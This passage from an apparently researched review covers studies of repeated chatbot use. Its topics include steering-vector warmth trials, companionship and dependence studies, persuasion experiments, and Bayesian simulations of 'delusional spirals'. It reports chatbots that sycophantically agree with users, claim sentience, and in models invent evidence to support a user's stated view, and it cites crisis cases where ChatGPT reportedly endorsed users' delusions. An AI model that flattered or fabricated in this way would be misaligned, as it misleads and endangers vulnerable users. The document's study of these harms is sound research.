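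Boredom is less likely to carry over to chatbots. Schuman (1990) notes that a single advertisement can lose its effect with repetition, and tested campaigns that varied the advertisements. A chatbot varies its material far more than any campaign could, and each reply responds to what the user has just written. The downturn that Cacioppo and Petty found between three and five hearings might therefore come much later in a conversation, or not at all. The downturn also depended partly on people feeling pressured, and a chatbot that agrees with the user puts little pressure on them. But a chatbot may still bore the user once it has run out of new points on a policy question.

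Some of the things that protect people from believing repeated claims could also fail in a conversation with a chatbot. Ye and colleagues found that the illusory truth effect was 0.10 standard deviations when people judged whether a claim was true the first time they encountered it, and 0.47 when they only read or heard it. Signs that a claim was false, such as an unreliable source or a later correction, reversed the effect on average. Signs that a claim was true were associated with a larger effect (0.70, compared with 0.43 when there was no sign either way), but this difference disappeared under one assumption about missing data.

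Brooks's repeated reality checks should have protected him, but he made them by asking ChatGPT. If his lawyers' account is right, each check ended with what would count in these experiments as a sign that the claim was true.

The number of exposures is also far higher than any psychologists have tested. Users in the logs that Moore and colleagues analysed received an average of more than 3,000 messages endorsing a delusion. The messages didn't all endorse the same claim, but if they had, 3,000 exposures would be almost seven doublings beyond Hassan and Barber's maximum of 27. At the rate in the last part of Hassan and Barber's curve, about 0.06 points per doubling, the average truth rating would rise from 4.9 to 5.3 out of 6. At the rate in the text-message experiment, about 0.2 points per doubling, it would reach 6 before the 3,000th message.

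## Experiments that repeated AI conversations over weeks

A few experiments have had people talk to a chatbot repeatedly for three or four weeks. Some effects grew with repetition, others faded, and average wellbeing hardly changed. In the one study that returned to the same topic every week, participants mostly kept their original convictions. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to one conversation or many, and a typical participant spent only a few hours with the chatbot.

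### Setting a chatbot's warmth

The largest experiment, by Kirk and colleagues, ran in the UK from April to June 2025. They studied how people respond to what they call relationship-seeking, which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. Here, a "warm" chatbot does a lot of this and a "cold" one avoids it.

Written instructions to be warm or cold are unreliable, because a user can ask the chatbot to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which shape the words that follow. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add at one layer:

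new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

To find the vector, the researchers had language models write thousands of examples, each with two replies, one that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They searched for numbers that made the first kind of reply more likely when added to the activations and less likely when subtracted. The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the intensity, and the trials used five values from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). Llama-3.1-70B, the model used, behaved as usual at 0.

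Steering made the chatbot's style hard to override. In a simulated test, users asked the chatbot to change its style halfway through, for example to talk like a close friend. The steered model's score for relationship-seeking moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models given only written instructions moved by about four points.

However, the vector also changed how readily the model agreed with people. On tests of sycophancy, the model's average score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, though the trials used a slightly narrower range of λ. When a warm chatbot had a larger effect than a cold one, its greater tendency to agree may have been part of the reason.

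In the longer trial, 2,028 adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, or about 20 conversations. Of the 1,996 who began, 91% finished. In the shorter trial, 1,506 people took part in a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later. Both trials randomly assigned each person a level of warmth, a type of topic (personal and emotional, or UK policy) and a chatbot that could or could not remember earlier conversations.

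### One conversation compared with twenty

The table shows how far apart the groups were at the end of each trial, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Groups compared | After a month of conversations | A month after one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI is conscious | Warm and cold chatbots | 4.93 | 0.88 (not significant) |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | Warm and cold chatbots | 5.83 | 1.29 (not significant) |
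| Wish for AI companionship in future | Emotional and political topics | 7.50 | 2.70 (not significant) |

These figures are differences between groups, not increases over the month. After four weeks, people with a warm chatbot scored 4.93 points higher than people with a cold one on five questions about whether AI is conscious, has feelings or knows that it exists. Most participants still thought that AI isn't conscious. The result is relevant to the crisis cases, where chatbots in the logs often claimed to be sentient, because it shows in a randomised trial that a chatbot's manner can shift what people believe about AI in general.

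The evidence that the shift required repeated conversation is weaker, because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two trials. All the participants came from the same pool of paid volunteers, but someone who signs up to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may differ from someone who signs up for one session. Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to the warm chatbot, so the 4.93-point gap is good evidence that warmth had an effect. But the gap may be bigger in the longer trial partly because warm chatbots have more influence on the kind of person who volunteers for a month of conversations.

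The questions about consciousness also came at different times, on the day of the last conversation in the longer trial and about a month after the only conversation in the shorter one. Some of the shorter trial's effect may have faded by then. In the 2025 persuasion trials, about 40% of the change in political opinions remained after a month. If changes in beliefs about AI fade at the same rate, a gap of 0.88 points after a month would have been about 2.2 points right after the conversation.

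A significant result in one trial and a non-significant result in the other also don't prove that the two effects differ. The gap between warm and cold chatbots in the wish for companionship differed by 4.5 points between the trials. A rough calculation from the reported statistics gives an interval of about 0 to 9 points for that difference, so the evidence that the month had a larger effect is borderline.

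Even if the trials were fully comparable, their results would fit two different explanations of how the belief in AI consciousness developed. In one, the first conversation creates a gap of 2.2 points and the next 19 add 2.7 more. In the other, each conversation adds about a third of a point, and 97% of the effect lasts until the next day, as in the earlier model. Twenty conversations would then produce a gap of about 5 points, but the effect of a single one would be too small to detect a month later.

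The accounts differ on what longer use would do. If each conversation adds a third of a point, daily use would eventually more than double the gap. Under the first account, the gap may already have nearly stopped growing. Kirk and colleagues asked about consciousness only once in each trial, so their data can't show which account is right.

The two trials are easier to compare on whether participants said goodbye to the chatbot, because both measured this on the day of a conversation. Participants learned that the researchers were about to shut down the servers, and could either say goodbye or finish immediately. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. After the month of conversations, 44% chose to say goodbye.

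People were about 1.6 times as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one conversation. Kirk and colleagues describe this as twice as likely, but their figure of 2.02 is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of people who said goodbye divided by the number who didn't. If 44% said goodbye after a month, half those odds correspond to about 28% after one conversation. Dropout can't explain much of that difference. Even if none of the people who left early would have said goodbye, the rate after a month would still have been about 40%.

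Attachment could explain the extra goodbyes, and people who said goodbye reported more sadness about the conversations ending. But people may also have wanted to mark the end of a month's work, and volunteers for the longer trial may have been fonder of chatbots from the start. The coldest chatbot also received unusually many goodbyes. About 16% of the people who said goodbye to it felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at other levels of warmth.

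### What grew and what faded during the month

Comparisons within the longer trial are not affected by differences between the two sets of volunteers. After every conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was, and once a week they answered questions about attachment. If the gap between two randomly assigned groups widens over time, repeated exposure is a more plausible explanation than a difference in who signed up.

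| Rating | Groups compared | Gap at the start (points) | Gap at the end (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot is | Warm and cold chatbots | 11 | 4 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | Emotional and political topics | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | Emotional and political topics | 4.2 | 9.3 |

The start and end are the first and twentieth conversations for engagement, and the first and fourth weeks for the other two ratings. People had therefore already had five conversations by the first measurement of those two ratings.

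The warm chatbot lost about 60% of its early advantage in engagement. Its ratings fell by 0.17 points per conversation, while the cold chatbot's rose by 0.19, so roughly half of the narrowing came from people liking the cold chatbot more as they got used to it. The two chatbots' helpfulness ratings barely differed at any point. Developers who choose between chatbots by first impressions would overestimate how much people will enjoy the warmer one after a month.

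Reliance moved in the opposite direction. The measure covered whether people wished they could discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and whether they had acted on its advice or used its information. People who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more than people who discussed policy, and the gap grew by about 40% in three weeks. This is some of the best evidence in these experiments that an effect can build up. But a widening gap doesn't show which group changed, and some of the widening may come from people in the policy group losing interest.

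Some effects appeared early and then stayed the same. People with a warm chatbot rated it about 14 points closer to "friend" on a tool-to-friend scale, although participants on average still saw it as more of a tool. Kirk and colleagues found no significant change in these ratings from week to week, which suggests that people had formed their view within the first five conversations.

People's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week on average, and faster with the warm chatbot. Over the same period, their sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by 1.9 points a week. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the conversations created a desire for company that a feeling of mutual understanding did not satisfy.

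The rise in sadness is hard to interpret, however, because most of it came in the last week. Every Friday, participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", and on the last Friday the conversations were ending for good. A straight line through the four weeks would slope upwards whether attachment grew steadily or sadness jumped once, when people learned that they were about to lose access.

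Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship were highest at λ = 0.5 and lower with the warmest chatbot. The median model released in 2025 was about as warm as the experimental chatbot at λ = 0.28. A longer trial with the warmest possible chatbot could therefore underestimate the effect of a moderately warm product.

### People who wanted the chatbot more but liked it less

Researchers who study addiction distinguish between liking something and wanting it, since people can crave a drug they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this pattern in each participant. They estimated one trend for how likeable and engaging the person found the chatbot, and another for how sad the person felt at the end of each week. They sorted people by the directions of the two trends.

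| Liking | Sadness at the end of the week | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | 45.2% |
| Falling | Rising | 23.0% |
| Falling | Falling | 18.1% |
| Rising | Falling | 13.8% |

The researchers regard the 23% whose liking fell while their sadness rose as showing signs of dependency, which is much weaker than a diagnosis. The main classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a person whose ratings changed by a few points could count. The jump in sadness in the final week would also have moved people into this group. The trial with one conversation can't provide a comparison figure, because a trend requires several measurements.

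The differences between randomly assigned groups are more informative. The share of people who showed the pattern was roughly 4 percentage points higher with a warm chatbot than with a cold one, or about one more person in every 23. It was 9 percentage points higher among people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional topics than among those who had neither, or about one more in every 11. Kirk and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the expected direction and reach significance more easily.

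### Wellbeing and memory

After four weeks, emotional health was the same with warm and cold chatbots, with an interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way. Social health, which covered loneliness and contact with other people, differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which was also not significant. The intervals for both outcomes are narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects of warmth over a month.

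These results don't rule out an effect of talking to any chatbot, because everyone in the trial talked to one. If cold and warm chatbots had made people lonelier by the same amount, the comparison would show no difference. Rare reactions are also hard to detect in an average. Participants had a button to report harm, but they used it only for technical problems.

After a month, people who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with participants in the shorter trial, those who discussed politics for a month had better emotional health, and those who discussed emotions had about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations may have failed to improve emotional health rather than directly harmed it, but this relies on comparing people across the two trials.

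Immediately after a conversation, people felt 2.5 points more positive with a warm chatbot than with a cold one, but the improvement in mood from the warm chatbot shrank over the month. A trial that measured mood after only one conversation would have found a benefit that had little relation to how people felt weeks later.

Memory had less effect than the lawsuits might suggest. For half of the participants, GPT-4o summarised each day's conversation, and the chatbot received the summaries the next time. These participants rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 in the other group. But memory had no detectable effect on how much people liked the chatbot or on their wellbeing. It made the chatbot seem more like a friend, by 3 points, and AI in general seem more conscious, by 4.5 points.

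The researchers' explanation is that a warm manner already gives people the impression of being remembered. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm chatbot rated its memory 13 points higher than those with a cold one. The lawyers for Irwin and Brooks link their clients' delusions partly to ChatGPT's expanded memory. The trial is a limited test of that claim because its conversations were short and on topics from a menu, so the chatbot had no elaborate private theory to remember and develop.

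### Loneliness and dependence in other month-long trials

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to text or voice versions of the chatbot and gave them different instructions for using it. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

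In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the randomly assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this is a correlation, and loneliness may lead people to talk to chatbots more. The trial therefore provides experimental evidence about voice, text and instructions, but not about the amount of use.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) had earlier described a benefit of voice in the same trial, after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. That adjustment weakens the comparison because, if a pleasant voice leads some people to talk for longer, voice and text users with equal amounts of use are no longer randomly assigned groups. The difference between them may come from the kinds of people who talked that much in each condition.

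Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary use of ChatGPT. They ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to find signs of emotion, such as loneliness or affection towards the chatbot. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. They also tracked usage by about 6,000 heavy users for three months.

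A small number of people had a large share of the emotional conversations. Very heavy users, such as the top tenth, tended to show more signs of emotional dependence and have less contact with other people. Yet in a survey of 4,076 people, power users and other users gave broadly similar answers on average, and only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend. Average differences between heavy and ordinary users can therefore be modest even when a few people are deeply involved. The survey included only people who chose to answer a pop-up, so it may have missed some of these deeply involved users.

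In the trial, a conversation counted as emotional if the classifiers flagged any message in it, so longer conversations had more chances to be flagged by mistake. This bias matters for research on dose because, without an adjustment for length, longer conversations would look more emotional even if their messages were no different. Phang and colleagues acknowledge the bias and include an analysis that adjusts for length.

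Unlike these trials, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had a control group that didn't talk to a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companionship app, or playing word games. Both groups completed four surveys.

In the trial, Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, comparing final scores would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Comparing each person's later answers with their first would make smaller differences detectable, but the trial could still have missed an effect several times as large as those Kirk and colleagues could rule out between warm and cold chatbots.

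Guingrich and Graziano found that Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their social lives. The measure captured the size of the impact but not its direction, so someone who felt that Replika had helped a friendship could get the same score as someone who felt that it had harmed one. People who wanted more social connection at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, but Guingrich and Graziano found no such link for loneliness.

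They interpret this to mean that a desire for connection makes the chatbot seem more human, which then increases its impact. The trial randomly assigned the chatbot but not how human it seemed, so the causal order could be different. For example, a change in someone's social life during the three weeks might have led them to see Replika as more human.

### Returning to the same topic every week

The month-long trials mostly measured attachment and wellbeing, but Kirk and colleagues also collected data on persuasion. In the political conversations, the chatbot argued for a policy, and participants rated their support before and after. Once a week, it also discussed moral dilemmas with them and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. These data may show whether people become easier or harder to persuade over a month, but the researchers plan to report the moral and charity results in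 a separate paper.

The *Talk2AI* project studied the opinions of 770 Italian participants over four weekly sessions of ten turns. Each participant discussed one topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation) with the same language model throughout. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

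After each session, people rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they were of their initial arguments. These ratings tended to stay the same from week to week, a pattern Carrillo and colleagues call "longitudinal inertia". They take it as a sign that people remained anchored to their original opinions even after repeated exposure to the AI's arguments.

The result is weak evidence about repeated persuasion, because nobody told the chatbots to persuade. According to the dataset paper by Carrillo and colleagues, the model had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the user's first message, keep its replies to about 100 words and stay on the subject. The website also encouraged participants to question the chatbot or tell it why it was wrong. A chatbot instructed to win people over to a fixed position might have had a different effect over the four weeks.

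The experiment also had no control group, so steady ratings don't prove that the chatbots had no effect. The chatbots could have offset a change that would otherwise have happened, such as one caused by four weeks of news.

The timing and wording of the questions add to the uncertainty. Participants rated their conviction only after each conversation, so the first rating already includes any effect of the first session. Every session began with a new statement of at least 50 words, and the question about "your initial arguments" could refer to that statement or to the one from the first week. Someone who gradually changed position could therefore report being 80% convinced each time, but of different arguments.

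Participants also reported how much the conversation had changed their opinion. This measure relied on them to notice and remember the change, and it didn't record the direction. The before-and-after ratings in the Hackenburg trials avoid both problems.

Many people also dropped out. Of the 2,644 who registered, 814 completed all four sessions, and 770 (29%) remained after checks for careless or incomplete answers. Those who left may have been more or less persuaded than those who stayed, so the losses could bias the results in either direction, as can also happen when participants choose when to end a conversation.

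Participants who trusted language models more, and who were more agreeable, more outgoing and fonder of complex thinking, reported more change. The title of the results paper claims that AI can persuade only susceptible people, which is more than the data support. Some people may give high ratings on every scale. The researchers measured trust again before each session, so from the second week onwards trust could be a result of earlier conversations as well as a cause of later change.

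A smaller study suggests that repeated persuasion can work each time without making people better at judging for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month. Participants judged whether news items were real or fake, then discussed them for up to nine rounds with a version of GPT-4o that tried to correct their mistakes. Afterwards they judged new items on their own.

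Accuracy improved by 21% on average during the sessions with AI, but by the fourth week, people's accuracy on new items without AI was 15.3% lower than at the start. Rani and colleagues suggest that people came to depend on the chatbot. Everyone in the study used it, so the decline could also have come from tiredness or harder items. If dependence is the explanation, the accumulated effect was on how people judged claims, and a trial that measured only belief in the discussed items would have missed it.

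### How much contact the trials involved

The trials lasted weeks but included little conversation. The table gives totals calculated from their schedules or message counts. The number of turns for Fang and colleagues is based on the assumption that the message count includes both sides of the conversation.

| Trial | Conversations per person | Total contact | Span | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
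| Kirk and colleagues, longer trial | About 20 | 100–200 minutes | 4 weeks | Other versions of the chatbot |
| Fang and colleagues | About 32 | About 150 turns | 4 weeks | Other versions of the chatbot |
| Guingrich and Graziano | One a day | At least 210 minutes | 3 weeks | Word games |
| Carrillo and colleagues | 4 | 40 turns | 3 weeks | None |

Carrillo and colleagues report more than 60,000 turns in the results paper, while the dataset paper gives 30,800. The larger figure counts the user's message and the reply separately.

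Participants in the longer trial by Kirk and colleagues spent less time in conversation over the whole month than Raine's lawyers allege he spent on an average day, which was 3.7 hours (222 minutes). The schedule also kept every conversation short, whereas most messages in the crisis logs came from long conversations. These trials can show the effects of many brief conversations, but they didn't test conversations that last for hours.

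## How user and chatbot reinforce each other over many rounds

In most of the trials described so far, the chatbot argued for a position that researchers had chosen or discussed a topic from a menu. Many people in the crisis cases brought their own idea, and the chatbot agreed with it. Agreement can still change what someone believes if each round builds on the last. The user mentions a hunch, the chatbot supports it, the user comes back slightly more confident, and the next reply builds on that confidence. Because these effects add up, no single message needs to be very persuasive.

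Simulations show that when a user and a chatbot reinforce each other over many rounds, even a careful reasoner could become almost certain of something false. Experiments with people have had mixed results, and none lasted long enough to test this properly. Tests on language models show that a chatbot's answers change as a conversation gets longer.

### A model of a user and an agreeable chatbot

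Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The user wants to settle a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulations, one answer is true and the other false. Each round is one turn and has four steps:

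1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous has a 60% chance of saying so.
2. The chatbot privately collects two facts, such as a study result and a report of a side effect. Each fact has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the true answer and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing to the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and invents a result if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
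4. The user updates their belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

The chatbot's sycophantic replies support whichever answer the user has just given. Chandra and colleagues started every user at 50% confidence and counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" whenever a user became at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

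### How belief grows from one reply to the next

The arithmetic is simplest in odds, which are the user's belief in the false answer divided by their belief in the true one. At 50% belief, the odds are 1. A fact that points to the false answer has a 3 in 5 chance of appearing if that answer is right and a 2 in 5 chance if it is wrong, so each reply that supports it multiplies the odds by 1.5:

odds after n supporting replies = starting odds × 1.5ⁿ

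| Supporting replies in a row | Odds | Belief in the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 77.1% |
| 7 | 17.1 | 94.5% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 98.3% |
| 11 | 86.5 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 129.7 | 99.2% |

A reply that supports the true answer divides the odds of the false answer by 1.5, which cancels one reply supporting the false answer. To pass 99% confidence in the false answer, a user needs 12 more replies for it than against it. The 2025 persuasion trials averaged seven turns, which can raise confidence to 94.5% at most, and even their maximum of ten turns is too few to reach 99%. In this model, a conversation as long as a typical trial therefore can't produce a catastrophic spiral.

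The minimum of 12 depends on how informative each fact is, which Chandra and colleagues set arbitrarily at a level they considered plausible. If facts pointed to the true answer four times out of five, each reply would multiply the odds by four, and four replies would be enough. The researchers report that changing the settings affects the overall rates but not the pattern across conditions.

The feedback comes from the first step. As users become more confident in the false answer, they state it more often and so receive more support for it. If p is the user's current belief in the false answer, then

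chance that the next reply supports it = π × p + (1 − π) × 0.4

| Current belief in the false answer | Impartial chatbot (π = 0) | π = 0.6 | π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 46% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 52% | 60% |
| 80% | 40% | 64% | 80% |
| 95% | 40% | 73% | 95% |

An impartial chatbot supports the false answer 40% of the time, whatever the user believes, so users usually end up believing the truth. With π at 0.6, replies are more likely to support the truth until the user's belief in the false answer passes about 57%, after which they are more likely to support the false answer. One or two misleading replies at the start can therefore determine which answer a user ends up believing. By this formula, a little over a third of users would eventually become more than 99% confident in the false answer.

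### What the simulations found

Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot but still happened, because misleading facts sometimes pile up by chance. The rate rose with π, was significantly higher than this baseline even at π = 0.1, and reached 50% at π = 1. At π = 1, the chatbot only repeats the user's opinion back in the form of evidence, so the truth has no influence and users are as likely to become certain of one answer as of the other.

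Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that invented facts at random rather than to please the user. It caused spirals too, but fewer than the chatbot that pleased the user did at every value of π above zero. Both chatbots made things up, so the difference measures how much the feedback adds to the effect of unreliable information.

They then tried two remedies. The first was to make the chatbot truthful, so that it could choose which fact to report but not invent one. This reduced spirals without eliminating them. When the user states the false answer, the chatbot has a 64% chance of having at least one supporting fact to report out of two, whereas an impartial chatbot would report a supporting fact 40% of the time. With ten facts to choose from, the 64% would rise to over 99%. A real chatbot has far more than two facts to draw on, so the simulations may underestimate how much a truthful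 but selective chatbot can mislead.

The second remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. The user started with no idea how sycophantic it was and worked that out from the replies. Spirals became much rarer, but their rate remained significantly above the baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5. The rate began to fall once π reached 0.6, because constant agreement is easy to notice.

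When Chandra and colleagues combined the remedies, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was 0.2 or higher. The truthful chatbot misled forewarned users more often than the one that invented facts, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

### How realistic the model is

The results depend heavily on π. Chandra and colleagues cite research by Fanous and colleagues that puts it at 50% to 70% for leading models. But Batista and Griffiths (2026) note in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that models in that research switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. If π were that low, replies would favour the truth on balance even for a user already certain of the false answer, and spirals would be uncommon.

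The model also exaggerates the danger by treating every reply as independent evidence. A real chatbot often makes the same point in different words, and a perfect reasoner would give the repetition no extra weight. A chatbot with only five separate arguments would take such a user to 88% and no further. But real people don't fully discount repetition, as the research on repeated claims shows.

The model also assumes that evidence never loses its effect. If a tenth of the accumulated evidence lost its effect before each new reply, the total could not exceed ten replies' worth, and belief would level off at 98.3%. Forgetting probably matters little during one long night. With one reply a week and the 40% monthly retention found for political opinions, the limit would be about five replies' worth of evidence, and belief would level off at 89%. In a model with forgetting, a burst of conversation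 would therefore be more dangerous than the same number of turns spread over a year.

The simulated user never hears from anyone else, which also exaggerates the risk for most people. In the model, an outside fact of ordinary strength would offset the effect of only one reply, so it would barely affect a user who was 99% sure. Yet Brooks began to give up his belief after consulting a second chatbot, so an independent verdict can have a much larger effect than the model predicts. The assumption is more realistic for someone who talks to a chatbot all day and to few other people.

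Starting users at 50% makes spirals easier to reach. Few people would think there was a 50% chance they had discovered faster-than-light travel. A user who began at 1% would need 23 more supporting replies than opposing ones, and would rarely mention the idea. The model explains how someone could become more certain of a belief they already half hold, but not how they come to believe something outlandish.

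Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That limit holds for people who reason badly from the same evidence, but not for people who ignore what a chatbot tells them. In the trial that measured opinion after every message, more than half of the participants barely changed their views. Someone that stubborn would be safer than the simulated user, who at first takes every reply at face value.

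### Confidence without accuracy

Batista and Griffiths proved a related result about averages. Suppose a user is 60% sure of answer A and 40% sure of answer B, and the chatbot generates evidence as if whichever answer the user states were true. With evidence of the same strength as in the first model, there is a 52% chance that the next piece supports A and raises the user's belief in A to 69.2%. There is a 48% chance that it supports B and lowers the belief to 50%. The average is

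0.52 × 69.2 + 0.48 × 50 = 60

so on average the user's belief hasn't moved. The same holds in every later round. After many rounds, about 60% of such users will be nearly certain of A and 40% nearly certain of B, whichever is true. A persuasion trial that compared average opinions would find no effect, even though everyone had become much more confident.

Batista and Griffiths tested whether confidence rises without accuracy in practice by giving 557 people a modified version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three must be even. In each of three rounds, they stated a rule and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. After each of the first two guesses, a chatbot, GPT-5.1, gave them another sequence. The median participant took 5.4 minutes to finish the study.

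The researchers varied the number sequences the chatbot showed. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by 2" might next see 8, 10, 12, which fits the guess, or 2, 8, 14, which doesn't.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chose sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chose sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
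| Gave random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The default chatbot had no instructions to agree with anyone, but it produced similar results to the one that always confirmed the guess. People who saw random sequences were five times as likely to find the rule. About 16% of that group left before giving a final confidence rating, but even if everyone who left had failed to find the rule, the group's success rate would have been around 25%.

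Confidence rose by only a few points after two new sequences. Participants rated whichever rule they had just proposed, so the change sometimes compares confidence in two different rules. The large fall in the random group probably reflects people who had given up a wrong rule and weren't sure of the next one. The puzzle was abstract and participants had no stake in the answer. As in the model, the chatbot was their only source of evidence.

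### When an agreeable chatbot makes people less extreme

A larger experiment found that advice from a sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to a normal chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none. The chats averaged three minutes and about nine messages, or four to five turns.

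To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann counted the considerations the chatbot raised for and against each person's leaning. On average, 62% of the considerations the normal chatbot raised supported the person's leaning, and it was more agreeable than critical in every task. They sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that this level of sycophancy was typical.

The chats nevertheless brought people's decisions closer together. Compared with no chat, the gap between people who had leaned opposite ways shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. The gap narrowed significantly in ten of the 30 tasks and showed signs of widening in only one, about how much to pay for coffee. Of 249 experts asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

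For the more sycophantic chatbot, the supportive share rose to 77%, and the narrowing almost disappeared. Sycophancy therefore pushed people towards their initial leanings, but even this chatbot didn't make them significantly more extreme than having no chat.

If supporting and opposing considerations had carried equal weight, the normal chatbot should have strengthened people's leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the opposing ones carried more weight because people were less likely to have thought of them already. On tasks with a correct answer, the normal chatbot also made people more accurate. This seriously challenges the feedback model, in which supporting and opposing facts always count equally.

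However, the loop had little chance to develop, because each person's six or seven chats were all about different decisions. Nobody returned to the chatbot with a strengthened view of the same question. In a longer conversation, the opposing considerations might run out, or the chatbot might stop raising them. The decisions also had little to do with people's identity or private theories.

In both experiments, chatting made people more confident. In the second, people became more certain that their decision was right, and the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further than the normal one. A chatbot can therefore make people more confident whether it has brought them closer to a sensible answer or further from it.

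### Signs of a loop in real conversations

Researchers can't ethically try to induce delusions in a trial, so *The Dynamics of Delusion* looked for feedback in the logs of the 19 users with delusional conversations. Mehta and colleagues used the language model's labels to build a statistical model that predicts from earlier messages whether the next one will endorse a delusion. It allows for four influences: the user's on the chatbot, the chatbot's on the user, the user's on their own later messages, and the chatbot's on its own later messages. Each influence has a strength and a half-life, the number of turns it takes to fall by half.

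| Influence | Half-life (turns) | Average increase in the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | 1.5 times |
| User on themselves | 2.40 | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot on itself | 2.52 | 3.0 times |

The model fitted the data significantly worse without the chatbot's influence on the user, as would be expected if the chatbots contributed to the delusions and didn't merely echo them. A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot that soon wore off. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest average influence by far was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones.

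The half-lives are short, and only about 1% of a single chatbot message's effect on the user would remain after five turns. In this model, influence builds up over a long conversation because new delusional messages arrive before the effects of earlier ones wear off. In the same logs, conversations tended to continue longer after romantic messages and claims of sentience, which would give user and chatbot more time to reinforce each other.

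The method tests whether one thing helps predict another, which doesn't prove that it causes it. An event outside the conversation, such as a sleepless night, could make both sides' messages more delusional for a while. Two delusional replies in a row may mean only that the subject hasn't changed. The labels are also imperfect, and they describe only what someone wrote. A message's effect on the text disappears over five turns, but belief may last much longer.

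### How a chatbot's answers change as a conversation grows

The simulations keep the sycophancy rate constant, but a real chatbot's behaviour can change because each reply depends on the text before it. In the debates that Jiang and colleagues studied, for example, the chatbot moved towards the user's position. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured such changes by asking models for their positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions, having them debate another model for ten rounds, and asking again.

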